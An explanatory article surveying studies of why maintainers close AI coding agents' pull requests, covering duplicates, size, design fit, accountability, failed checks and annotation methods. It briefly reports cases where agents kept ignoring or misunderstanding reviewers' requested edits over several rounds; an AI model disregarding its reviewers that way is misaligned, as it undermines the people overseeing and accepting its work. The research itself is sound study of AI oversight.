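# Why human reviewers reject AI-generated code changes for reasons other than functional defects

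## Code review, pull requests and the reasons for rejection

In code review, a programmer other than the author reads a change to a program before it is merged, or accepted into the project's code. On GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, an author submits the change as a pull request (PR), which the project can discuss, revise, merge or close. Maintainers have the authority to merge pull requests and the duty to look after the code afterwards. A reviewer is anyone who examines a proposed change, often a maintainer.

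Coding agents are AI systems that plan, write, test and submit code changes with little human involvement. Many of their pull requests are rejected, which in the research literature means closed without a merge. Sometimes the code is broken, but people also reject working code because someone else has already fixed the problem, the change runs to thousands of lines, or nobody can explain the code. Better code would not by itself remove those reasons, so they matter for how people can oversee agents that write software.

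### From task to decision

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), which describes a large dataset of agent pull requests, follows one ordinary case. It starts with an issue (a bug report or request on a project's GitHub page), which someone assigns to Copilot, GitHub's coding agent. Copilot writes a patch and opens a pull request with a detailed description. A human reviewer comments, and Copilot replies and addresses the comment in a follow-up commit (a recorded batch of edits).

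Copilot edits on a branch, a parallel version of the code, inside a temporary environment. According to GitHub, it can run automated tests there, as well as linters, which check code for style and suspicious constructions. Once the pull request is open, continuous integration (CI) runs automated builds, tests and style checks on every proposed change. GitHub's *Pull requests* describes a page where the reviewer finds the CI results on one tab and, on others, the discussion, the commit history and the diff, which shows line by line what the change adds and removes.

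By default, CI does not run on Copilot's pull requests until a person has looked over the changes and pressed a button, because CI jobs can have access to passwords and other secrets (GitHub, *Review output from Copilot*). The wait slows work down, and GitHub has added a setting that lets administrators remove it (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). If a project requires approvals, approval from the person who asked Copilot for the change does not count, so another reviewer has to approve it.

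A reviewer then reads the code and may ask for revisions. If so, the agent (or the person running it) edits the code and CI runs again, perhaps several times. Eventually a maintainer merges the pull request, or somebody closes it.

### What review is for

Programmers most often rank finding bugs as their main reason for reviewing code, but bugs account for a modest part of what they write in reviews. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird observed and interviewed 17 developers at Microsoft around 2012, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Of the programmers, 44% ranked finding defects first and 39% ranked code improvement first, meaning readability, consistency and the removal of dead code. Smaller groups named finding better solutions, spreading knowledge, keeping the team aware of changes, and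 sharing ownership so that more than one person understands each part of the code.

The comments focused even less on bugs. Code improvements accounted for 29% of them and defects for 14%, mostly small logic errors. The second most frequent category was questions and answers about the purpose of a change, and interviewees described understanding the change as the hardest part of reviewing. Comment counts are a rough measure, since one comment about a security hole can matter more than fifty about variable names, and a comment is not a rejection. But the counts fit the long-term obligations of merging code, because maintainers have to understand it, repair it and build on it after its author has gone. A reviewer therefore has reason to ask whether a change suits the rest of the design and who will fix it when it breaks, even if it works today.

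AI-written code seems to be pushing reviewers further in this direction. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at one large multinational company. Of the 322 who answered the relevant question, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. One welcome reason is that AI tools now catch many small faults before a person looks at the code. Another is that reviewers spend more effort checking whether a change addresses the right problem. These findings rely on the recollections of the roughly 9% of people who responded, at a company that encourages the use of AI, so they are better evidence for the direction of the shift than for its size.

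### Working code that a project may still refuse

A code change has a functional defect if it fails to solve the stated problem or breaks something that worked. There are five other kinds of reasons to reject a change, and one invented example can illustrate them all. Suppose a small open-source library reads dates from text and crashes on 29 February. Someone gives the issue to an AI agent, which finds the mistake and submits a fix. The fix stops the crash and passes every test, but the maintainers might still reject it.

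- The project does not want the change, or no longer needs it. Another contributor's fix went in the night before, so the agent's version is superseded, meaning that another change already does the same job. Or the maintainers plan to delete the date reader in the next release.
- The change fits the design or conventions badly. The agent wrote its own leap-year function although the library has a calendar module that everything else calls. Both give the right answer today, but from now on somebody has to keep the two in step.
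- The change is too costly to review. The fix itself takes six lines. The agent also renamed functions and rearranged forty files, and the six lines sit somewhere in a diff of 3,000.
- Nobody answers for it. A maintainer asks why the new code refuses years before 1583. There is a decent reason (the Gregorian calendar began in October 1582), but the person who ran the agent does not know it and never replies.
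- A rule or legal condition is unmet. The contributor has not signed the project's contributor licence agreement, which sets the terms on which the project may use the code, or the project does not take AI-written code.

GitHub's *Incorporating changes from a pull request* gives two typical reasons for closing a pull request without merging it, both of the first kind: the project no longer needs the change, or another branch has a rival solution. *PatchTrack* (2025), a study of pull requests whose authors acknowledged using ChatGPT, includes five that ended over administrative matters such as an unsigned licence agreement. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 47% of respondents said that at least half the time they met changes that were too large. The figure was 27% for code that reimplemented something the project already had, and 24% for authors who could not explain or justify a change.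 These are complaints rather than rejections, since a reviewer may object to any of these problems and still merge the change.

The kinds overlap. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) treats much of the third and fourth as one property, reviewability, which is how far a change comes with the context, evidence, limited scope and responsible person that a reviewer needs. The kinds also overlap with functional defects. For example, a second leap-year function is harmless until someone corrects one copy and forgets the other.

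### Failed checks and closed pull requests

Failed CI runs and closed pull requests are poor guides to why a project refused a change, even though they are the obvious machine-readable signals for counting reasons across thousands of pull requests.

A CI failure can come from a failing test, which usually indicates a functional defect, or from a style rule. Li and colleagues mention linters, formatters and licence headers among the checks that an agent's change may have to satisfy. The leap-year fix could fail CI for breaking a convention, such as a limit on line length, or for not meeting a rule, such as a required licence header. A failed build is harder to classify without reading the log, because either the change or a fault in the build system may have caused it.

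Researchers know that failed checks are an imperfect measure of defects, but they count them for lack of a better one. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) counted the failed checks on each pull request as a proxy for broken tests, style violations and other failed validation. When they labelled rejections by hand, they classed "CI/test failure" as a fault in the code. One of their examples is a maintainer telling Copilot to fix its merge conflicts or close the pull request. A merge conflict arises when two changes touch the same lines, so it can happen to code that works. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) also treat failing checks as a sign that the agent failed. This is defensible for judging whether the agent delivered something the project could merge, but it probably overstates how often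 the code was defective. A pull request can also have no failed checks because CI never ran, as happened on Copilot pull requests where nobody pressed the button to start it.

"Closed" is vaguer still. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), by Watanabe and colleagues, and *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), by Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, both count a merged pull request as accepted and one closed without a merge as rejected. Their rejections therefore include pull requests closed by authors, coding agents and bots as well as by reviewers. Nakashima and colleagues quote one contributor who withdrew a large change with an apology and a promise to split it up, and another who had only wanted to see how Copilot would handle the task. Devin, a commercial coding agent, withdrew one of its own pull requests after more than seven days of inactivity. Projects also run bots that close stale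 pull requests, and *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) attributes 30 closures, 9.2% of the unmerged bug fixes in its sample, to this kind of cleanup.

Some researchers try to narrow the set of pull requests they study. Peralta and colleagues dropped 1,249 pull requests on which no human had commented. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, examined 1,786 contributions that maintainers had flagged as low-value AI output and recorded who closed each one. Neither method can establish why a pull request was rejected if the thread gives no reason. Such unexplained rejections made up 67.9% of the sample that Nakashima and colleagues read.

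### How researchers recover the reasons

Because the automatic signals are so unreliable, annotators have to read the discussion under each rejected pull request, often along with its commits and CI results. In most studies, they assign each pull request one main reason for rejection. Some studies take their list of reasons from earlier work. Watanabe and colleagues used one from a study of refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does), and Nakashima and colleagues adopted that list, adding categories when none fitted. Ehsani and colleagues built their own list by open coding, in which annotators label a batch of threads, compare notes, and group recurring labels until the set stops changing.

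To check that the labels do not depend on who happens to be reading, two people label the same items independently and compute Cohen's kappa, which measures how far they agree beyond chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. If two people sort 100 pull requests into "defect" and "other", each uses "defect" 40 times, and they agree on 80, then p_o is 0.80 and p_e is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

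When Ehsani and colleagues labelled their first 50 pull requests, agreement between annotators (kappa) was only 0.55, so the reasons for rejection were far from obvious. The annotators discussed their disagreements, added a category for agent-specific misbehaviour, and labelled 50 more, which raised kappa to 0.91 across all 100. Each annotator then labelled 250 alone, so most of the 600 pull requests were labelled by only one trained annotator. Peralta and colleagues had two people code every pull request, reached a kappa of about 0.90, and labelled ambiguous cases "unknown".

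A high kappa means that two readers interpret a thread the same way, not that the thread contains the maintainer's real reason for rejecting the change. A maintainer who has lost patience with a contributor can just write "superseded". Two readers can also agree that a pull request has no comments, which raises the kappa even though the reason for the rejection remains unknown.

Allowing only one main label per pull request also loses information. A 3,000-line fix that also duplicates the calendar module has two problems, but the annotator can record only one. In the sample of Ehsani and colleagues, one maintainer complained that a change was a lot to review and asked for smaller ones. The annotators labelled this as an unwanted feature, though another team might well have labelled it as a problem of size. Raskin and colleagues let a pull request have several reasons. They did not compute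 agreement on those reasons because they regard disagreement between readers as information, and they reported kappa (0.90 to 1.0) only for simpler questions, such as who closed the pull request.

### The AIDev dataset

Much of this research draws on AIDev, a public dataset of 932,791 agent pull requests from 116,211 GitHub repositories (a repository is a project's store of code). It has a cutoff of 1 August 2025 and covers five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains that the dataset's compilers identified agent work by the accounts that agents post from, the labels that their platforms attach and traces in the commit data. The dataset would therefore miss code that someone had an agent write and then submitted under their own name with no such trace.

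Researchers who study review discussions mostly use the subset of AIDev that includes comments, reviews and full timelines. It contains 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with at least 100 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced an earlier edition of AIDev, which held 456,535 pull requests and required at least 500 stars for its subset. Peralta and colleagues also used the 500-star threshold, so two studies of AIDev may not cover the same projects. Codex accounts for 21,799 pull requests in the 100-star subset, about two-thirds, and Claude Code for 459, so an average over the whole subset mostly reflects Codex.

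The agents in the AIDev subset date from early to mid 2025. According to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), the subset runs from December 2024 to July 2025. OpenAI released Codex on 16 May 2025, so the Codex pull requests cover about eleven weeks. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) still takes its 465 pull requests from AIDev. The dataset's figures for how often agent code fails to work describe that generation of models. Its findings on other reasons for rejection may stay accurate for longer, because better code does not stop a pull request from being a duplicate. Even that is not certain, since an agent that searched the open pull requests before starting work would presumably submit fewer duplicates.

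## Rejected Claude Code pull requests in early 2025

Anthropic released Claude Code, its coding agent, on 24 February 2025. Many pull requests made with it include "Generated with Claude Code" in their descriptions, so researchers can find them with a text search. For *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe and colleagues collected such pull requests up to 30 April 2025 and read all the rejected ones. They concluded that most rejections came from project circumstances rather than flaws in the AI's code. However, nearly two-thirds of the rejected pull requests contained no explanation, so the data support this conclusion only for the rejections that were explained.

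### The matched comparison

The search covered projects with at least 10 GitHub stars and returned 797 pull requests, of which 54 were still open and so had no outcome. For the remaining 743, Watanabe and colleagues looked for an equal number of pull requests that the same people had written without an agent in the same projects. They found enough for 567, in 157 projects, and dropped the other 176.

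Because the study matches pull requests by author and project, a difference in merge rates can't be explained by agent users being weaker programmers or contributing to stricter projects. But matching also excludes most newcomers who submit only AI-written code, since they have no handwritten contributions to the project to compare. The people who remain seem to be insiders. Half of the merged Claude Code pull requests were merged within 1.23 hours, and half of the human ones within 1.04 hours (not a statistically significant difference), which is fast for a stranger waiting on a volunteer maintainer. The study is therefore weak evidence about unsolicited AI contributions from people the project doesn't know.

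Projects merged 475 of the 567 Claude Code pull requests (83.8%) and 516 of the 567 human ones (91.0%). The difference is statistically significant, but only 238 (42%) of the human pull requests date from the same weeks as the Claude Code ones, because Watanabe and colleagues had to go back as far as April 2024 to find enough. Projects merged 87.0% of those 238.

The 87.0% figure cuts the gap from 7.2 percentage points to 3.2, though Watanabe and colleagues take it as a sign that the longer window did no harm. The smaller gap could easily be chance in samples of this size (a standard test of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.25). Some of the recent "human" pull requests may also contain unlabelled AI-written code, which would narrow the gap. Claude Code's pull requests probably did fare somewhat worse than the same people's own work, but 7 points may overstate the difference.

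The Claude Code pull requests were also longer. They added a median of 48 lines, compared with 24 for the human ones, although both typically changed two files. Their descriptions had a median length of 355 words, compared with 56. When the researchers labelled a sample of merged pull requests by purpose, 39.9% of Claude Code's had more than one purpose, compared with 12.2% of the human ones.

Mixed purposes can make a change harder to review. But the most common mixtures combined a new feature, a bug fix or a refactoring with its tests, which many maintainers would ask for if they were missing. The labelled sample contained only merged pull requests, so it can't show whether projects were more likely to reject the mixed ones.

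### Reasons for the 92 rejections

Two annotators assigned one main reason for rejection to each of the 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests. The table below groups a few of their smaller categories and gives each count as a share of all 92 pull requests and of the 33 with any comment to classify.

| Recorded reason | Pull requests | Share of all 92 | Share of the 33 with comments |
|---|---|---|---|
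| The project chose or already had another solution | 11 | 12.0% | 33.3% |
| Opened only to run automated checks | 5 | 5.4% | 15.2% |
| Technical fault | 4 | 4.3% | 12.1% |
| Too large | 3 | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| Obsolete | 3 | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| Contributor stopped responding | 2 | 2.2% | 6.1% |
| No value to the project, or outside its interests | 2 | 2.2% | 6.1% |
| Merge conflicts | 1 | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| Distrust of AI-written code | 1 | 1.1% | 3.0% |
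| Comments too ambiguous to classify | 1 | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| No explanation | 59 | 64.1% | n/a |

The five pull requests in the second row were never meant to be merged. They were opened to see whether the automated checks would pass, so no reviewer rejected them. Excluding them raises the merge rate slightly, to 84.5%.

In the one case of distrust, a contributor to Beekeeper Studio, a database tool, closed their own pull request because they were worried about validating Claude's output. This case did not involve a suspicious maintainer either. In the previous section's terms, nobody was willing to take responsibility for the change.

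"Technical fault" covers more than functional defects. Two of the four pull requests in that row were poorly designed, and a third was unnecessarily complicated because the project's existing themes could do the same job. Only the fourth, a change to PyTorch's testing infrastructure, broke something, and the closing comment also listed hallucinations and unrequested styling changes alongside the broken user interface.

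The count of technical faults could also be too low. In both cases labelled as inactivity, a reviewer raised a problem with the code, the contributor never addressed it, and the pull request closed automatically. These two could reasonably be counted as technical faults, which would raise the total from four to six.

### Three closed pull requests

One of the two design cases comes from ZenML, a framework for building machine-learning pipelines. To save its intermediate results, a pipeline has to serialize them, which means converting objects in memory into a format that can be stored. According to ZenML's *Materializers*, each type of data has a class that defines how to serialize, save and load it, show it on the dashboard, and extract metadata for tracking and search.

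Claude Code's change bypassed the project's serialization mechanism, and the maintainers closed it for violating the architecture. Code like this can save and reload a file correctly, but data that bypasses the mechanism may not appear later on the dashboard or in searches.

The second case is a pull request to Mattermost, a workplace chat platform, that was meant to improve performance. The maintainers accepted that it was technically correct but closed it because it did not address the bottlenecks that mattered. Tests would be unlikely to reveal this problem, since a program can give the right answers and even run one function faster without users noticing a difference. A reviewer has to know where the software spends its time to judge the change.

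In the third case, somebody closed a large change to SolveSpace, a computer-aided design program, and explained that it would be easier to review as several smaller pull requests, each with a narrower purpose. If the project later merged those smaller pull requests, most of the code entered the project even though the study counts the original as a rejection.

### Recomputing the shares without unexplained cases

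Watanabe and colleagues write that most rejections stem from project context, such as when other developers had implemented the change, somebody had submitted it purely for verification, or it was too large. These three reasons account for 19 pull requests, which is 21% of all 92 rejections and 58% of the 33 with comments.

A broader count, covering every reason except technical faults, distrust and the ambiguous case, gives 27 pull requests. That is 29% of all rejections and 82% of those with comments. On either count, such reasons account for most of the rejections with comments, but not most rejections overall.

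For the claim to hold across all 92 rejections, at least 47 would have to be about project context. On the generous count, that requires 20 of the 59 unexplained rejections, or about a third. On the narrow count, it requires 28, or just under half. Both are plausible, but the public record can't confirm either. The technical share could be anywhere from 4% (4 of 92), if none of the unexplained rejections involved a technical fault, to 68% (63 of 92), if all of them did.

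The unexplained rejections may not resemble the explained ones, because people don't leave comments at random. A team that has just merged another fix may see no need to explain why it is closing the duplicate, which would make superseded changes an even larger share of the unexplained rejections. But someone who opens a pull request, sees that Claude's code is useless and closes it a minute later has no one to explain it to, which would raise the share of technical faults instead. It is hard to tell from the threads alone which of these is more common.

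There were also only 33 commented rejections. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 27% for technical faults and from about 20% to 50% for changes with another solution. The exact order of the smaller categories is therefore not very reliable.

The two annotators who labelled the pull requests agreed on 63 of the 92 (68.5%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, which the researchers describe as moderate. If they had agreed on all 59 unexplained rejections, they would have agreed on only four of the other 33. More likely, they also disagreed about whether some threads gave a reason, so the division between explained and unexplained rejections is somewhat uncertain.

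Some of the disagreement probably comes from overlapping categories. For example, the annotators classed an OpenAdapt pull request as obsolete because a newer contribution had addressed the same functionality, but it would have fitted just as well under "another solution". This kind of disagreement doesn't matter if similar categories are combined. Another solution, obsolescence, lack of value and lack of interest all mean that the project didn't need or want the change, and together they cover 16 of the 33 commented rejections. Without the five pull requests that nobody intended to merge, that becomes 16 of 28, or 57%. One of those 28 was rejected for a recorded functional defect.

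When people explained why they closed a Claude Code pull request, they usually said that the project had no use for it and rarely said that the code was broken. This claim is weaker than the one Watanabe and colleagues make, but it is easier to defend. They classified the rejections of Claude Code's pull requests but not the 51 rejections in the human group, so their classification doesn't show whether the pattern is specific to agents. Nakashima and colleagues later reused the categories to compare five agents.

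### Repairs before merging

Rejected pull requests are only part of the evidence about defects, because reviewers and authors can fix a faulty change instead of closing it. Of the 475 merged Claude Code pull requests, 261 (54.9%) had only one commit, which the researchers took to mean that nobody had revised them. The share among merged human pull requests was 58.5%, and the difference is not statistically significant.

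The other 214 had further commits after the first submission. In the median revised pull request, people added two commits before merging, and these changed 94.3% as many lines as the original submission. Human pull requests needed about as much revision.

Two of the researchers then read the additional commits and labelled what they changed, allowing several labels for each pull request:

- Bug fixes appeared in 102 of the 214 revised pull requests, or 47.7%. Claude Code tended to handle errors too optimistically. In one case, the original code only issued a warning when a file operation failed, and the revision made it stop the program so that it couldn't carry on with corrupted data.
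- Documentation changes appeared in 29.0%. One revision deleted installation instructions for optional dependencies that no longer applied after the code had changed.
- Refactoring appeared in 27.1%. In one project, Claude Code had repeated the same start-up logic in several places, and a reviewer moved it into one shared module.
- Style corrections appeared in 23.4%, including unused imports and imports in the wrong order.

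Less often, people added tests (16.4%) or extended the feature (15.4%). Claude co-authored revisions in 88 of the 214 pull requests, so people often used it to help fix its own work.

The researchers recorded one rejection for introducing bugs or breaking functionality, but they found bug fixes in 102 pull requests that projects later merged. Functional defects were evidently much more common than the reasons for rejection suggest. If a useful change has a bug, someone can fix it and the pull request then counts as accepted, but extra commits can't make a duplicate change necessary. The rejected group therefore collects the problems that revision can't solve, and defects appear less common there than they were in the code as first submitted.

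Counts of rejections will also tend to understate some of the other problems, because these can be fixed before the change is merged. A change that fits the project's design badly can be merged after a refactoring, as happened with the repeated start-up logic, and a reviewer can correct a style violation in a minute, while superseded and unwanted changes still appear in the counts.

The size of the undercount is uncertain. The annotators agreed on 64.1% of the revision labels before resolving their differences. Some later commits may have fixed bugs that the pull request's author spotted before a reviewer did, and others may have repaired older code. The researchers did not classify revisions to human pull requests, so the 47.7% is not evidence that Claude Code's work had more bugs than its users' own. But even if only a quarter of the 102 pull requests contained a real defect introduced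 by Claude Code, about 25 would have been repaired and merged, compared with the one that a project recorded as rejected for breaking something.

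## Four studies of rejected pull requests from several coding agents

Watanabe and colleagues studied a single agent and had only 33 rejections with explanations to classify. Four larger studies followed in 2026, and their estimates of how often the agent was at fault differ. Peralta and colleagues attribute 35.7% of rejections to agent failures and conclude that these were not the main cause. Ehsani and colleagues attribute 22% of the rejections they studied to the code. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, studied only bug fixes. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, studied only changes related to security.

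All four teams sampled the more popular projects in AIDev, so they studied the same generation of agents over roughly the same months. Much of the disagreement comes from which pull requests each team selected and how it labelled those that ended without comment, timed out or had failed checks.

### The reasons on record

Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 rejected pull requests across all five agents. By the time they came to analyse them, 38 were no longer accessible, which left 562. (The paper gives its percentages out of 600, so they run slightly low.)

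Abujadallah and colleagues sampled 306 of the 1,497 rejected fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. They left out Codex because its pull requests carry only a "codex" label, which does not show what the agent contributed to the fix.

Rabbi and colleagues searched AIDev for terms such as "vulnerability", "injection" and "crash", then used a Gemini model to remove false matches. Projects had merged 354 of the remaining 675 pull requests and rejected 219, and the researchers labelled every rejection.

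The table below groups the labels from these three studies under common headings. The counts for Rabbi and colleagues are calculated from their published percentages. Peralta and colleagues published only three broad classes, so the table leaves out their study.

| Recorded reason | Ehsani and colleagues | Abujadallah and colleagues | Rabbi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason found | 228 | 151 | 85 |
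| Comments too ambiguous to classify | n/a | n/a | 11 |
| Inactivity | included above | 53 | 27 |
| Another change did the job | 142 | 18 | 11 |
| Unwanted, low-value or obsolete | 24 | 4 | 20 |
| Opened as a test, or contained only set-up | 13 | 1 | 7 |
| Failed checks, or failed or missing tests | 99 | 21 | 9 |
| Incorrect, incomplete or breaking code | 34 | 22 | 23 |
| Poor design or wrong approach | n/a | 8 | 13 |
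| Style or formatting | n/a | n/a | 8 |
| Agent broke down or hit a usage limit | n/a | 26 | n/a |
| Agent ignored reviewers' instructions | 9 | n/a | n/a |
| Wrong branch, repository or description | 9 | 2 | n/a |
| Licence or ownership | 4 | n/a | n/a |
| Distrust of AI-written code | n/a | n/a | 4 |
| Merge conflicts | n/a | n/a | 1 |
| Total | 562 | 306 | 219 |

Many of these labels cover more than their names suggest. Ehsani and colleagues define an "unwanted feature" as one that maintainers call unnecessary, misaligned or unintended, and they count 24. But their examples include the maintainer's complaint about having a lot to review and "Too old already superseded by more recent pushes", which sounds like a duplicate. The count of 24 is therefore too high for features that maintainers rejected because they did not want them. The list also has no category for size, so the study can't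 show how often maintainers rejected a pull request for that reason.

The eight "wrong approach" cases have a similar problem. Abujadallah and colleagues use this label when the project solved the issue with a different implementation, as when a maintainer told Copilot that they "went a different way". Watanabe and colleagues would probably have recorded these cases as replaced by another solution. Counting them that way would raise the number of superseded fixes from 18 to 26.

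A duplicate isn't always wasted work either. Somebody closed a pull request to PyGraphistry, a graph visualisation library, because a newer one consolidated all the related changes. Some of the agent's work may have entered the project through the newer pull request, as may also have happened after somebody asked for the oversized SolveSpace change to be split up.

Among the 26 cases where the agent broke down or hit a limit, Abujadallah and colleagues include pull requests with no commits to review, and they quote a developer who closed one because Devin had become unreachable. These are product failures, and nobody rejected the code on its merits. In the nine cases of ignored instructions, a reviewer did engage, but the agent kept misunderstanding or disregarding the requested edits, sometimes over several rounds.

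Rabbi and colleagues found explicit distrust of AI in only four of 219 rejections (1.8%), fewer than the eight (3.7%) that failed on style or formatting. But maintainers who distrust AI-written code can reject it without saying why, and 85 of the 219 pull requests were closed without comment, so the number who felt distrust could be much larger.

### Failed checks and size

Ehsani and colleagues compared the merged and unmerged pull requests among all 33,596 in the AIDev subset, without relying on anyone's stated reasons. Projects had merged 71.5% of them. Documentation changes had the highest merge rate (84%) and performance improvements the lowest (55%), with bug fixes at 64%. Some of the unmerged pull requests were still open, so not all of them had been rejected.

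To compare the groups, they used Cliff's delta. It pairs every merged pull request with every unmerged one, and then subtracts the share of pairs in which the merged one has the lower value from the share in which it has the higher value:

δ = P(merged > unmerged) − P(merged < unmerged)

The result was −0.17 for lines changed, −0.10 for files changed and −0.24 for failed checks. In a random pair of one merged and one unmerged pull request, the unmerged one changes more lines 17 percentage points more often than it changes fewer. Merged and unmerged pull requests still overlap considerably in size. Ehsani and colleagues describe the difference in failed checks as moderate, but it is small by the usual thresholds, which put the start of medium at about 0.33.

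They also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a merge change with each measure while the others stay fixed. Each additional failed check lowered the odds by about 15%. The coefficient for each additional line in the paper's table is −0.0000028, which implies a drop of about 0.3% per thousand lines. The paper also states that each additional line lowered the odds by about 1%, but this can't be right, since a 100-line change would then have little more than a third of the odds of an empty one.

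That figure may be too low, because a few enormous changes can lower the estimated effect of size for all the others. The model also doesn't account for which agent wrote the code or which project received it, so it can't separate the effect of size from differences between agents or projects.

The size of a change and failed checks are probably connected. Among the rejected fixes that Abujadallah and colleagues labelled, those with technical problems (nearly all CI failures) changed a median of 293 lines, compared with 103 for those with faulty implementations. A longer change has more opportunities to break a check, so some rejections that annotators recorded as CI failures may have occurred because the agent attempted too much at once.

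### Recounting without the unexplained rejections

Peralta and colleagues sorted 353 rejections into three classes. They labelled 126 (35.7%) as agentic failures, meaning that checks or tests failed or a reviewer commented that the change did not work. Another 110 (31.2%) had workflow causes, such as duplication, inactivity or a submission that was only a test. The remaining 117 (33.1%) had unknown causes.

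They conclude that agent failures did not primarily drive rejection, but this does not follow from the counts. Agent failures are a minority only if the 117 rejections with unknown causes stay in the denominator. Of the 236 rejections with a known cause, 126 were agent failures, a slight majority of 53%. The 95% confidence interval for that share is about 47% to 60%, so the data are also compatible with a slight minority. Agent failures would make up 36% of all rejections if none of the unknown cases were agent failures, and 69% if all of them were.

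The next table repeats this calculation for the other studies. Only Peralta and colleagues use a class called agent failure, so the other rows add up the categories closest to it.

| Study | Counted as the agent's fault | Share of all rejections | Share of explained rejections | Treatment of inactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ehsani and colleagues | Failed checks; incorrect or incomplete code | 133 of 562 (24%) | 133 of 334 (40%) | Part of the "abandoned" group, here unexplained |
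| Peralta and colleagues | Failed checks or tests; comments that the change did not work | 126 of 353 (36%) | 126 of 236 (53%) | Workflow cause |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | Failed CI; breaking changes; incorrect, incomplete or misdirected fixes | 53 of 306 (17%) | 53 of 155 (34%) | The fix lost its relevance |
| Rabbi and colleagues | Bugs and breakage; poor design; failed or missing tests; style | 53 of 219 (24%) | 53 of 123 (43%) | Separate category |

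What counts as the agent's fault is debatable. Counting the nine cases of ignored instructions raises the share for Ehsani and colleagues from 40% to 43%. Counting agents that broke down or hit a limit raises the share for Abujadallah and colleagues from 34% to 51%. Rabbi and colleagues cite missing test coverage as an example of a social or process factor, although an agent that submits a security fix without adequate tests has arguably done an incomplete job.

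Ehsani and colleagues attribute 228 of 562 unmerged agent pull requests to abandonment by reviewers. They describe this as most of them, but it is only 41%. It is also doubtful whether abandonment is a reason for failure at all. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that only 39.7% of the pull requests in the same subset drew a review or comment from any account other than the author's, while 71.5% of all pull requests in the subset were merged. Even if every pull request with such feedback had been merged, at least 44% of the merged ones would have had none. Since so many pull requests are merged without outside feedback, a lack of feedback can't by itself explain why one failed.

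There is also reason to think that the shares in the "explained" column are too high. Peralta and colleagues report that their unknown cases had neither comments nor CI failures. A pull request closed without comment would therefore count as unknown if its checks passed, but apparently as an agent failure if they didn't. Dropping the unknown cases removes silent rejections with passing checks but keeps those with failing checks, which raises the agent's share.

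The same thing seems to have happened in the sample of Ehsani and colleagues. They write that reviewers "at times" mentioned the failed checks, so in many of the 99 CI cases the annotators must have inferred the reason for rejection from the check results, which are a poor guide to it. Only 34 of their 334 explained rejections (10%) are labelled as incorrect or incomplete code. Watanabe and colleagues, whose scheme has no category for failed checks, attributed a similar share (12%) of commented rejections of Claude Code's work to technical faults.

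Relying on review comments also skews the count. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) summarises a study by Hindi and colleagues, who used a language model to classify rejections and found that functional failures dominated among those with review comments. Most rejected pull requests in that study had no comment attached to a line of code. Reviewers tend to write line comments when they think a change is worth reading closely, whereas they can reject a duplicate with one sentence in the main thread. Studying only pull requests with line comments therefore tends to select those where someone examined the code and found a fault.

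### Inactivity and the mix of agents

Abujadallah and colleagues report that relevance was the most common theme, accounting for 76 of their 155 explained rejections. But 53 of those 76 pull requests closed automatically after a period without activity. The project may no longer have needed the fix, the fix may have been wrong, or the maintainers may have been busy, so these cases belong with the unexplained rejections.

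With those rejections set aside, faults of the agent account for 53 of the remaining 102, or 52%, up from 34%. The same adjustment for Rabbi and colleagues gives 53 of 96, or 55%. Both figures are close to the 53% recomputed from Peralta and colleagues, which would be higher if the timeouts could be removed. The share in Ehsani and colleagues' sample stays at 40%, largely because the sample contains so many duplicates. Setting aside unexplained and timed-out rejections where possible therefore puts the agent's share at a little over half in three of the four studies. All four probably overstate this share because they count silent rejections with failed checks as the agent's fault.

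Much of the inactivity comes from Devin, which can withdraw its own idle pull requests. In the security study, inactivity accounts for 31.6% of the rejections of Devin's pull requests, compared with 12.3% for all agents. Devin also wrote 153 of the 353 rejected pull requests that Peralta and colleagues read, including 69 of the 110 with workflow causes.

The share of explained rejections that were agent failures therefore depends heavily on which agents are included. It was 35% for Devin (37 of 106) and 74% for Codex (54 of 73). Excluding Devin raises the share for the whole sample from 53% to 68%. The difference may have little to do with the quality of Devin's code, since a setting that closes idle pull requests can by itself produce many rejections in which nobody criticises anything.

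Merge rates depend just as much on the mix of agents. In the subset used by Ehsani and colleagues, Codex had a merge rate of 82.6% and Copilot had one of 43.0%. Excluding Codex lowers the overall rate from 71.5% to 50.9%.

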